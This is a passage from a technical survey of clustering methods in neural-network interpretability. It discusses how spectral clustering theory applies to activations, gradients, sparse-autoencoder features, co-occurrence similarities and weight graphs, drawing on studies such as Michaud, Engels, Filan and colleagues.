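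But the estimates come only from the last tokens of prompts with the same format, and ordinary text could fill more dimensions. Doimo and colleagues consider density estimates reliable up to about 15 or 20 dimensions, and the middle layers are already close to that limit. The consistency theorems are stricter and would require vastly more than 9,181 items for 16 dimensions.

### Where the assumptions come closest to holding

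The last layers of image classifiers fit the theory best, with $k$ equal to the number of classes. The later layers of language models fine-tuned to choose between a few answers fit it next best. Both kinds of network have to sort their inputs into a few outputs, and activations that lead to the same output gather around the same vector. Ordinary next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible outputs, and the model must also keep information about the context, so the pressure towards separate groups is much weaker.

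In language models processing ordinary text, whether activations form separated dense regions depends on the layer. Middle layers are probably the worst place to look for such regions, because their intrinsic dimension is highest. Early layers have a lower dimension and more distinct density peaks, but those peaks are the most likely to reflect shared wording. Just after the middle, the dimension drops, but so does the number of peaks, and in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B without fine-tuning the peaks have little to do with the answers.

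Distances between activations are also more reliable in some models than in others. Text-embedding models are usually the safest choice because their training directly rewards cosine similarity between related texts. In Parupudi's comparison, nine of the ten embedding models had fairly even variance, but only one of the nine plain language models did. Among plain language models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo have much smaller outlying coordinates than Qwen2.5-1.5B. Interpretability researchers often use GPT-2, but it is a poor test case for clustering because a single coordinate accounts for so much of the distance between its activations.

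## Clustering activations and learned features by similarity

Most of the theorems are about a Gaussian kernel applied to distances between points. The best-known clustering studies in interpretability instead group gradients or dictionary directions, and they measure similarity by angle or by how often two features are active together. These similarities have no kernel scale σ, so the limit σ → 0 does not apply to them.

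### Predictions with similar gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn a large number of separate skills, and used spectral clustering to look for them. Each item was one prediction, meaning a token together with the text before it. For each prediction they computed the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the weights would have to change to alter that loss fastest. They reasoned that two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients. If θ is the angle between two gradients, their similarity is

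$$A_{ij} = 1 - \theta_{ij}/\pi ,$$

which is 1 for the same direction, ½ for perpendicular directions and 0 for opposite ones.

One study took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and used scikit-learn to group them into 400 clusters. Many of the clusters were coherent. Most contained predictions of the same token, but a few were more abstract, such as one where the model continued a numerical sequence.

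The loss may explain part of the tendency towards single-token clusters. At the model's output, the gradient is $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The cosine between two such vectors is at least ½ if they have the same correct token and at most ½ if they don't. The gradients for the weights also depend on the context, so their cosines can fall outside these limits, but they are computed from output gradients that are already grouped by correct token.

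The choice of 400 clusters has no theoretical basis. Michaud and colleagues expected the cluster sizes to follow a power law with exponent −1.08, and estimated −1.24 by combining results for many values of $k$. On an artificial task with known subtasks, the method gave an exponent of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4. They call the method "neither very principled nor scalable". The method also assigns each prediction to one skill, although they think most predictions draw on several.

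Angular similarity makes it nearly impossible to read $k$ off the eigenvalues. Suppose the 10,000 gradients form 400 perfect clusters of 25, with a cosine of ½ within clusters and 0 between them. The similarities are then ⅔ and ½. Each item has a degree of 5,003.5, of which only 16 comes from its own cluster, so a random walker leaves the cluster 99.7% of the time. The normalised Laplacian without self-edges has these eigenvalues:

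- 0, once
- 0.9993, 399 times
- 1.0001, 9,600 times

The first 400 eigenvectors still identify the clusters perfectly, because a uniform background affects only the constant eigenvector. But the only visible jump comes after the first eigenvalue, so the usual rule would give $k=1$.

The theorem by von Luxburg and colleagues for a fixed kernel comes closest to covering this study. Gradients scaled to length one lie on a sphere, which is compact, and their similarity is continuous and positive unless two gradients are exactly opposite. The sample can also grow, because there is always more text. However, the theorem excludes eigenvalues equal to 1, and the informative eigenvalues in the example differ from 1 by only 0.0007. If the sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, it is about 0.01 for 10,000 items, which is larger than this gap. The theorem guarantees that the clusters eventually stabilize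 as the sample grows, but not that they are stable at 10,000 items.

### Directions in a dictionary

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered the directions $w_i$ of sparse autoencoders to find concepts that need more than one dimension, such as the ring of weekdays. An autoencoder could cover the plane of a ring with two directions, but both would be active at almost every point. The sparsity penalty instead favours many directions spread around the ring, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring directions then have high cosine similarity, so clustering them should reveal the plane.

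For GPT-2, they clustered about 25,000 features from layer 7 by angular similarity, with $k=1000$. They inspected about 500 of the clusters by hand and found three clear rings representing weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. They also rebuilt the activations from each cluster's features alone and scored how hard it was to break the resulting shape into simpler parts. The three rings ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on this score.

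Angular similarity is poorly suited to finding whole rings. Suppose directions evenly cover two rings in perpendicular planes. A direction's average similarity to the rest of its own ring is ½, because its high similarity to near neighbours is offset by its low similarity to points on the opposite side. Its similarity to every direction in the other ring is also ½. Separating the two planes gives a normalised cut of 1, while cutting both rings in half gives a lower, and so better, value of 0.83. Engels and colleagues report that spectral clustering separated the planes exactly in a toy test of this kind. That would be surprising with the formula above, but would make sense if their similarity measure treated opposite directions as alike. The problem is probably milder in GPT-2, where the rings look more like the rim of a cone, because directions around the rim share a component and so are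 not opposite to each other.

Spectral clustering was too slow for the 65,536 features of their Mistral 7B dictionary, so they used a simpler method:

1. Join each direction to the two others with the highest cosine.
2. Delete every edge with a cosine below 0.5.
3. Treat each connected piece as a cluster.

This gave about 2,700 clusters, each with between 2 and 1,000 members. They inspected about 2,000 and found the weekday and month rings again, but nothing else as clear.

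This method is more closely connected to the maximum-margin partition than spectral clustering is. If every pair with a cosine of at least 0.5 had an edge, the connected components would be the single-linkage clusters at that threshold. For vectors of length one, a cosine of 0.5 means a distance of 1, so any two directions in different clusters would be more than 1 apart. Keeping only two neighbours per direction can break these clusters into smaller pieces, but the number of neighbours had little effect on the weekday cluster. The threshold mattered more. A low threshold merged nearly everything into one cluster and a high one left every feature alone, but the weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between.

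### Features that are active together

Two features can also be considered similar if they are active in the same texts. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They computed five measures of similarity from these records and ran spectral clustering with each.

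The measures can give completely different results. Suppose that out of 200,000 blocks, feature $a$ is active in 100 and feature $b$ is active in 10,000, including all of $a$'s. Feature $c$ is active in 100 blocks, and $a$ is active in none of them.

| Measure | Definition | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | blocks with both ÷ blocks with either | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dice | twice the blocks with both ÷ sum of the two counts | 0.02 | 0 |
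| Phi | correlation between the on–off patterns | 0.10 | −0.0005 |
| Simple matching | share of blocks where both are on or both are off | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Overlap | blocks with both ÷ count of the rarer feature | 1 | 0 |

Simple matching gives two unrelated rare features a higher similarity score than it gives a feature and another that is active whenever the first is, because it counts every block where neither feature is active as a match.

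With $k=2$ and the phi coefficient, one cluster was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With $k=3$, the English cluster split in two, with one part for dialogue and short messages and the other for scientific papers. Li and colleagues then clustered the same features by the cosine similarity of their directions and compared the two groupings. Their adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, was 954 standard deviations above its value for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's cluster from its direction outperformed the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

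These results rule out the hypothesis that a feature's direction is unrelated to the texts where it is active. But standard deviations measure how certain a difference is, not how large it is. With 16,000 features, chance agreement varies so little that, for two clusters of equal size, an adjusted mutual information of only 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations above chance.

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, compared features by the pattern of words around them. For each of 2,048 GPT-2 features, they built a graph of the 30 tokens that most often appeared near strong activations, with edges between tokens that occurred together. They measured the similarity of these graphs, reduced the result to two dimensions and ran k-means with $k=10$. To evaluate the clusters, they labelled each feature by whether its tokens were mostly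 symbols, mostly letters, mostly digits or a mix, and calculated purity, the share of features whose label matched the most common label in their cluster.

Purity was 0.760 for the graph method, 0.754 for clusters based on the cosine of the directions, and 0.854 for a simple comparison of token counts. The cosine clusters scored 0.754 both overall and on symbols alone, which suggests that symbols were the most common label in all ten clusters. In that case, putting every feature in one cluster would also have scored 0.754, only 0.006 below the graph method. Unlike the cosine method, the graph method produced some clusters made up mostly of letters. Its similarity measure has no scale to shrink, and it doesn't use a graph Laplacian, so none of the theorems about spectral clustering apply.

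Different similarity measures can also reveal different real structures in the same network, so there may be no single correct clustering. In a generative transformer trained on images, researchers compared image patches using two kinds of similarity between vectors from the attention layers. Similarity between keys and queries, which determine where attention goes, gave eigenvectors that followed the spatial layout of the scene. Similarity between values, which carry the information that attention moves, gave eigenvectors that followed the identity of objects.

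### Raising similarities to a power

Without a σ, the natural way to sharpen a similarity is to raise it to a power $p$, as power spectral clustering does with Gaussian similarities. For a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$s^p = \exp(-d^2/\sigma^2), \qquad d = \sqrt{-\ln s}, \quad \sigma = 1/\sqrt p .$$

So raising the power is the same as shrinking σ for an unusual distance measure, $d$. $d$ may violate the triangle inequality, but this doesn't affect Hofmeyr's proof, which applies the inequality only to the spectral coordinates.

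Let $s_{\text{out}}$ be the highest similarity between items in different clusters, and $s_{\text{in}}$ the weakest link needed to hold a cluster together. The steps of the proof for the unnormalised Laplacian show that the spectral coordinates of two items in the same cluster are at most

$$n^{3/2} k^{1/2} \left(\frac{s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}}}\right)^{p/2}$$

apart. This tends to zero as $p$ grows if $s_{\text{out}} < s_{\text{in}}$, while different clusters stay apart. The limit is single linkage on the similarities, so only their order matters.

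Dice similarity equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity, so both rank pairs in the same order and have the same limit. Angular similarity has the same limit as any other positive, increasing function of the cosine. Phi, overlap and simple matching rank pairs differently and can lead to different partitions.

Three complications limit this result:

- The cosine and the phi coefficient can be negative. Graph cuts then lose their usual meaning, and an even power would make opposite directions count as alike. One must first shift the values or replace negative ones with zero.
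- Scikit-learn's normalised Laplacian has no self-edges, so every cluster needs at least two members and the condition becomes $s_{\text{out}} < s_{\text{in}}^2$. Angular similarity is ½ even for perpendicular directions. If that is the highest similarity between clusters, every link that holds a cluster together must exceed 0.71, which means a cosine above 0.61.
- The power may have to be very large. With 10,000 items, 400 clusters, $s_{\text{in}} = 0.67$ and $s_{\text{out}} = 0.6$, the bound above drops below $\sqrt{2/n}$, roughly the smallest distance between clusters in the limit, only for $p$ above about 380. At that power, the two similarities become about $10^{-66}$ and $10^{-84}$, and a computer that adds them loses the smaller one to rounding.

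The bound is conservative, so a smaller power might be enough. But the studies above used the unmodified similarities ($p=1$), and the theorem gives no reason to expect their spectral clusters to be close to the maximum-margin partition. Anyone who wants that partition can run single linkage on the cosines.

### A scale that adapts to the data

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used a method that does have distances and a scale. They varied the weights of Pythia-14M at random around their trained values, and measured how the loss on each prediction varied together with the effect of changes in each attention head. This gave every prediction a *susceptibility vector* with one entry per head. They computed these vectors for 780,000 predictions from 13 text collections, joined each to its 45 nearest neighbours, and gave the edges the weights

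$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}\right),$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its 45th nearest neighbour.

This scale shrinks as the sample grows, but so do the distances between neighbours. If $x$ and $y$ have similar scales and $y$ is one of $x$'s 45 nearest neighbours, the edge between them has a weight of at least about 0.37, however large the sample. The small-scale theorem instead requires even slightly longer edges to become negligible beside shorter ones. The growing-sample results for nearest-neighbour graphs are a better match, but they require the number of neighbours to grow with the sample, because a graph with a fixed number eventually becomes disconnected as the sample grows.

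Gordon and colleagues used random walks instead of eigenvectors. Starting from a random prediction, their algorithm simulates a walk that keeps returning to its starting point, ranks the other predictions by how often the walk visits them, and cuts the ranking where the *conductance* is lowest. Conductance is the weight of the edges leaving a group, divided by the volume of the group or of the remainder, whichever is smaller. The normalised cut of a two-way split lies between the conductance and twice the conductance, so the algorithm has nearly the same objective as minimising the normalised cut, but it finds one group at a time.

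The method doesn't need $k$ in advance, and it can leave predictions unclustered. It rejects groups of fewer than 20 predictions and groups that include nearly everything the walk reached, which usually happens in the dense main body of the data. Hofmeyr's level-set theorem is about the dense regions, so it doesn't describe these clusters either.

The algorithm found 510 clusters. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their members. Some clusters separated different uses of one token, such as the asterisk for multiplication and for italics. Others grouped different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. About half of the clusters (259) matched a sparse autoencoder feature from the larger Pythia-70M.

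To test whether the clusters were specific to one small model, Gordon and colleagues built new graphs from the susceptibilities of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the conductance of the original clusters in each graph. The conductance was well below 1 in every model, while random groups scored about 1. This shows that the clusters carry over, but random groups are a weak baseline, and predictions of the same token might stay together in any model. When they clustered the larger models from scratch, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358.

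### What more data means for a dictionary

Predictions taken from text can roughly count as the independent draws that the growing-sample theorems require, but the directions in a dictionary depend on each other, because the autoencoder learns them together and a duplicate would serve no purpose. The researcher also chooses how many there are. A cluster of nearby directions shows how training divided up a limited dictionary, which isn't the same as a high density of activations. Li and colleagues do treat the directions as a sample when they estimate the entropy of the underlying distribution.

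At least three things could grow instead, and each has a different limit:

With more text, the co-occurrence frequencies of features in a fixed dictionary converge, and so does the similarity matrix computed from them. If there is a gap after the $k$th eigenvalue, the Davis–Kahan theorem implies that the space spanned by the first $k$ eigenvectors converges too. The clusters then become stable for that dictionary and that mixture of texts. More text doesn't affect cosine similarity between directions, because computing it requires no text once training is over.

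A larger dictionary may cover a ring more densely, as Engels and colleagues found in their toy experiments. But it may also split a general feature into several specific ones, so its directions are not simply more samples from the same distribution.

Dictionaries trained from different random seeds are independent, so one could pool their directions. A feature learned in every run would then appear as a tight cluster of near-copies, and the most obvious clusters in the pool would correspond to individual features rather than topics.

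Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can learn very different dictionaries of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features between such dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder vectors and between their decoder vectors. Only 30% of features were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one of about 33,000 from Pythia 160M. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Smaller dictionaries and longer training increased the overlap.

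Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found more agreement, using decoder vectors alone. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

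They also found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, although the individual directions differ. This would be expected if a concept fills a plane, because an autoencoder can place its directions around the plane in many equally good ways. If so, a cluster that spans the plane may be more reproducible than any feature in it. Clustering two dictionaries and comparing the subspaces of their clusters would test this. But the existing evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the subspaces of the unstable features have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 in a space of 768, and two subspaces that large overlap heavily anyway.

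### The argument from usefulness

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses. One can defend clusters in the same way. A cluster that helps predict or change what a model does is useful whether or not it approaches the widest gap, a dense region or any other limit.

Engels and colleagues tested the weekday ring by asking models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then moving the activation around the ring to represent a different starting day. In Mistral 7B, moving the activation in the plane that clustering had found at layer 8 shifted the model's output towards the new answer (a score of −2.01, where lower is better) nearly as much as moving it in a plane fitted directly to the task (−2.58). When they applied both planes at layer 6 without refitting, the clustered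 plane still worked, with a score of −2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect.

This is strong evidence for one cluster, but not for the method in general, which produced thousands of clusters and only a handful of clear rings. A ring also doesn't have to be useful to the model for a given task. GPT-2 has a weekday ring, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as random guessing among the seven days would get.

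In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represented each feature by the activations on which it was strongest and grouped features with similar distributions of activations. To test the groups, they had a language model describe each one from half of its members and then try to pick out the other half. When they sorted 200 features of Gemma-2-2B into 20 groups, this succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 62% for the best alternative, which used distances between dictionary directions. The margins in their theorems are the difference between a feature's best and second-best group, not the gap between clusters.

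In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over each sentence that a reasoning model wrote, then trained very small autoencoders, with 5 to 15 features, to sort the sentences by type of reasoning step. They chose the number of types partly by how well a language model could recognise them. For one model with 15 types, 93% of the features matched across random seeds, a far higher share than in large dictionaries.

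For each type, they then trained a vector that pushes the base model, which had no reasoning training, towards that type of step. They added the vectors only where the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model. Some of the gain may come from knowing where to intervene rather than from the types themselves. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the same procedure closed only 11% of the gap, although their types of reasoning step had scored about as well for clarity and consistency.

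## Clustering neurons by their connections and joint use

A neural network's weights already connect its neurons in a graph, so a researcher can cluster that graph directly, using the absolute value of each weight as the edge weight. To cluster activations or learned features, a researcher first has to choose a similarity measure.

This removes an arbitrary choice, but most of the theory no longer applies. The graph isn't built from distances, so the clusters have no spacing between them and there is no maximum-margin partition. There is also no probability density, so there are no level sets. The theorems about growing samples don't help, because a network has a fixed number of neurons, and a wider network is a different network, not a larger sample. Only results about graphs in general still apply.

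### A random walk on the weights

The random walker from the two-triangle example steps from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ with probability $A_{ij}/d_i$, where $d_i$ is the degree of neuron $i$. In the long run, the walker spends a share $d_i/\mathrm{vol}(V)$ of the time at neuron $i$, where $V$ is the whole graph. The chance of being in cluster $C$ and leaving it at the next step is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in C} \frac{d_i}{\mathrm{vol}(V)} \sum_{j \notin C} \frac{A_{ij}}{d_i} = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(C,\bar C)}{\mathrm{vol}(V)} .$$

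Dividing by the chance of being in $C$, which is $\mathrm{vol}(C)/\mathrm{vol}(V)$, gives the cluster's term in the normalised cut. So $\mathrm{Ncut}/k$ is the chance of leaving a cluster in one step, averaged over the clusters. The walk can go backwards through the layers and ignores the signs of the weights, so it does not model how the network computes.

In a graph with no structure, a walker leaves one of $k$ equal clusters with probability $1 - 1/k$, so the normalised cut is $k-1$. An untrained network can have a much lower value because each layer connects only to its neighbours. Suppose we cut the network into blocks of consecutive layers and divide each block at random into equal clusters. If a walker in block $b$ stays there with probability $w_b$, and the block has $c$ clusters, each cluster keeps the walker with probability $w_b/c$. Adding up all the clusters gives

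$$\mathrm{Ncut} = k - \sum_b w_b .$$

The table compares this formula with values that Filan, Casper and colleagues measured at $k=12$ before training in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). The calculation assumes the same total weight between each pair of adjacent layers and uses the best choice of blocks. The first and third networks are convolutional networks (CNNs), where a "neuron" is a whole channel of an image filter. The second is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), where each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

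| Network | Layers in the graph | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 3 | 11.0 | 10.90–10.95 |
| MLP | 6 | 10.2 | 10.2–10.4 |
| VGG, a deep CNN | 13 | 8.5 | 8.45–8.63 |

The match is partly luck, because the real totals differ between layers. But depth alone can explain why the VGG network starts with a lower normalised cut, so a low value is not evidence that training created modules.

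### What small eigenvalues guarantee

The Cheeger inequalities link the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to good cuts. Let $\phi$ be the lowest conductance, the quantity that Gordon and colleagues minimised, over all two-way splits. Then

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \le \phi \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2} .$$

The lower bound follows from the relaxation, because $\lambda_2$ is at most the best two-way normalised cut, which is at most $2\phi$. The upper bound holds because, if we order the vertices by their entries in the second eigenvector and try every threshold, at least one of the resulting splits has conductance at most $\sqrt{2\lambda_2}$. This guarantee limits how badly the relaxation can fail on graphs like the cockroach.

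The range between the bounds is wide. For the two triangles joined by a weak edge, $\lambda_2$ is 0.031 and $\phi$ is 0.016, close to the lower bound. For a ring of 100 equally connected vertices, $\lambda_2$ is 0.002 and $\phi$ is 0.02, ten times the eigenvalue. The ring has no groups, so a small eigenvalue guarantees that a cut with small $\phi$ exists, but not that the cut separates distinct groups.

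Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan extended the upper bound to $k$ groups. They proved that some $k$ disjoint groups always have conductance at most a constant times $k^2\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. Conductance never exceeds 1, so for $k=12$, even if the constant were 1, the bound would rule nothing out unless the twelfth eigenvalue were below 0.00005.

### Recovering planted groups

Another line of theory assumes that groups exist and asks when an algorithm can find them. In the simplest *stochastic block model*, $n$ vertices belong to two equal groups. Each pair has an edge with probability $a/n$ if both vertices are in the same group and $b/n$ if they are not, with $a > b$. In large graphs, an algorithm can do better than guessing only if

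$$(a-b)^2 > 2(a+b) .$$

If vertices have 10 neighbours on average, more than 6.6 of them must be in the vertex's own group for any method to detect the groups. Ordinary spectral clustering can fail even above this threshold, because in sparse graphs some leading eigenvectors concentrate on a few unusual vertices.

In dense graphs, by contrast, spectral clustering can detect extremely weak groups. Suppose 1,000 vertices form two equal groups and every pair has a random weight with standard deviation $s$. Let the average weight be $\mu + \epsilon$ within groups and $\mu - \epsilon$ between them. An eigenvector starts to reveal the groups once $\epsilon$ exceeds $s/\sqrt{1000}$. If the weights are absolute values of draws from a bell curve, those within groups need to be only about 5% larger on average than those between groups. At that threshold, a random walker would still leave its group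 on 48.8% of steps, compared with 50% if there were no groups.

Neurons in a trained network don't satisfy the assumptions of these models, because they are arranged in layers and training makes their weights depend on each other. But the example shows why a group can be statistically certain and still be far from separate from the rest of the network.

### Trained weights and shuffled weights

Filan and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of depth by shuffling the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the layers and their weights but changes which neurons each weight connects. For most experiments, they made 50 shuffled copies of each trained network and ran scikit-learn's spectral clustering with $k=12$ on the original and the copies. They called a network relatively clusterable if its normalised cut was lower than those of its shuffled copies.

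Their main networks were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to classify small images of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After training, they pruned 90% of the weights. They trained some networks with *dropout*, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In a follow-up with $k=10$ and 320 shuffled copies, the average chances of leaving a cluster were as follows.

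| Pruned MLP | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, no dropout | 71% | 74% |
| Digits, dropout | 67% | 74% |
| Clothing, no dropout | 70% | 73% |
| Clothing, dropout | 65% | 73% |

In 39 of the 40 networks, the normalised cut was lower than in every shuffled copy. Training therefore creates some grouping, and dropout strengthens it. But a random walker still leaves its cluster on about two steps out of three, so these clusters are far from separate modules.

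With $k=2$, none of the networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies, probably because the best two-way cut is between layers and shuffling doesn't affect it. By the block formula, cutting an MLP between its early and late layers gives a normalised cut of about 0.4, while dividing every layer in half at random gives 1.

The result also depends on the type of network. Six large image classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs, usually was not, unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning. Some MLPs trained with a penalty on squared weights had a normalised cut near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. The same weakness let two nearby outliers form their own cluster in the example with points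 on a line. Filan and colleagues retrained those MLPs.

Shuffling is an imperfect baseline because it also evens out the neurons' degrees. If training makes some neurons much more strongly connected than others, this could explain part of the difference from the shuffled copies, even if the neurons don't form groups.

Filan and colleagues tested whether grouping comes from separate computations by training networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits placed side by side. A network can recognise the two digits independently before adding them. These networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies than networks trained to name the shared class of two digits. But their normalised cut was not lower, so the result supports the idea only weakly.

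### Whether the groups matter to the network

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. They built graphs from either weights or correlations between neurons' activations, and divided each cluster by layer. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

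A group was *important* if removing it reduced the network's accuracy more than removing random groups did. The table shows two summaries for graphs built from weights. The first is high when an unusual number of groups are among the most important, and would be about 0.98 by chance. The second compares the average group with random ones, and is 1 when they are equally important.

| Network | Unusually important groups | Average importance |
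|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

Clustering therefore finds some groups that matter much more than random ones, but in two of these four networks the average group mattered less than a random one. A researcher could use the method to pick out groups for closer study, but shouldn't assume that every cluster has a function.

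They also tested whether groups were *coherent*, meaning that their neurons respond to related things. In one test, they optimised an image to activate a whole group. Clusters usually responded more strongly than random groups, especially in the CIFAR-10 network when the graph used correlations. This partly follows from the clustering method, because neurons with correlated activations are easier to activate together. They found almost no evidence that clusters specialise in particular classes. Removing a cluster tended to reduce accuracy more evenly across classes than removing a random group did.

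### Similar inputs and similar effects

Even within one layer, the grouping depends on how similarity between neurons is defined. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two families of similarity measures. *Upstream* measures count neurons as similar if they respond to the same inputs, for example if their activations vary together. *Downstream* measures count them as similar if changing them has related effects on the output or the loss. Each family had two basic measures, each with and without normalisation, for a total of eight.

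They grouped neurons by maximising the *modularity score*

$$Q = \sum_l \left[\frac{\text{weight inside } C_l}{\mathrm{vol}(V)} - \left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(C_l)}{\mathrm{vol}(V)}\right)^2\right],$$

where the first term counts each edge from both ends. The second term is what one would expect if edges formed at random but every neuron kept its degree, which avoids the main drawback of shuffling. For $k$ clusters of equal volume, $Q = 1 - 1/k - \mathrm{Ncut}/k$, so the two criteria then rank partitions identically. Unlike spectral clustering, maximising $Q$ also selects the number of clusters.

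Measures within a family usually gave similar groups, but upstream and downstream groups had little in common. For example, suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ detect vertical lines, while $c$ and $d$ detect horizontal ones. If $a$ and $c$ support one answer and $b$ and $d$ another, the upstream groups are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, but the downstream groups are $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$. Both partitions describe the network correctly, so a claim that some neurons form a module is incomplete unless it specifies whether they share inputs or effects. A weight graph mixes the two, because a neuron's edges include both its incoming and outgoing weights.

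### Training for separate clusters

If ordinary training doesn't produce separate modules, one could try to train for them. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, since the Cheeger inequalities link small eigenvalues to partitions with low normalised cuts. Gradient-based training can use this penalty because eigenvalues have simple derivatives. If a symmetric matrix has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that occurs only once, with unit eigenvector $u$, the derivative of $\lambda$ with respect to the matrix is $uu^\top$.

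In small pruned networks, the penalty reduced the normalised cut from 7.11 to 5.51, while accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. Without pruning, it reduced the cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled copies of the penalised networks had a lower average of 8.14. The penalty apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than it organised them into groups.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a more direct measure of separation, the share of squared weight that lies within clusters. For $k$ random clusters, this share is $1/k$. Spectral clustering of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with $k=2$ gave a share of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They reported similar results for the language model Pythia-70m and described the clusters as highly enmeshed.

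They then rewarded networks for a high share during training. They divided the neurons into four arbitrary blocks of equal size instead of looking for natural groups, because starting from spectral clusters gave no lasting advantage. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate clusters.

In the CIFAR-10 network, separate clusters led to smaller circuits, meaning the parts of the network needed to recognise each class. Circuits in the ordinary network had about 61% more parameters on average. The training discouraged only 1,024 connections out of about 271,000 parameters, so removing those connections cannot explain the difference. Smaller circuits are easier to analyse, but Golechha and colleagues measured the reduction in size only in small image models.

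Separation did not make the clusters more specialised. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks were just as specialised by class. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, hardly any groups specialised in a topic, with or without the reward, and the model trained with the reward performed worse. A group with few outside connections can still do several unrelated jobs, or share one job with other groups.

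### Neurons that matter on the same prompts

In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, connected neurons by joint use instead of weights. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and estimated how much each neuron influenced the predicted next token. For neuron $j$ with activation $h_j$, the score was

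$$\left| h_j \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j} \right| ,$$

where $p(\hat y)$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and joined pairs that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. The weight of an edge was a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the joint count exceeded the expected count.

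They grouped the neurons with an algorithm called Leiden, which doesn't use eigenvectors. In this version, it looks for the partition with the highest value of

$$\sum_l \left[\text{weight inside } C_l - \gamma \cdot \text{number of pairs in } C_l\right].$$

Merging two groups raises this value if the average edge weight between them is above $\gamma$, counting missing edges as zero. So $\gamma$ sets how strongly groups must be connected to merge. The researchers used six values of $\gamma$, from 32 to 1,024.

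The effect of a given $\gamma$ depends on the amount of text. Suppose two neurons are each selected on 1% of 10 million prompts. By chance they would appear together on 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they actually appear together on 2,000, the z-score is about 32, equal to the lowest $\gamma$. With 100 million prompts and the same frequencies, the z-score would be about 100. At a fixed $\gamma$, adding text therefore tends to merge neurons into larger groups, even though the model hasn't changed. For the partition to converge, $\gamma$ would have to grow with the square root of the number of prompts.

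Shilov and colleagues then tested the groups, which they call communities, on new prompts. Setting a community's neurons to zero had to change the next-token probabilities substantially, while setting only the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero had to leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. They always kept a few neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts. They also checked that setting the community to zero along with those other neurons changed the prediction, since otherwise the second test would be too easy.

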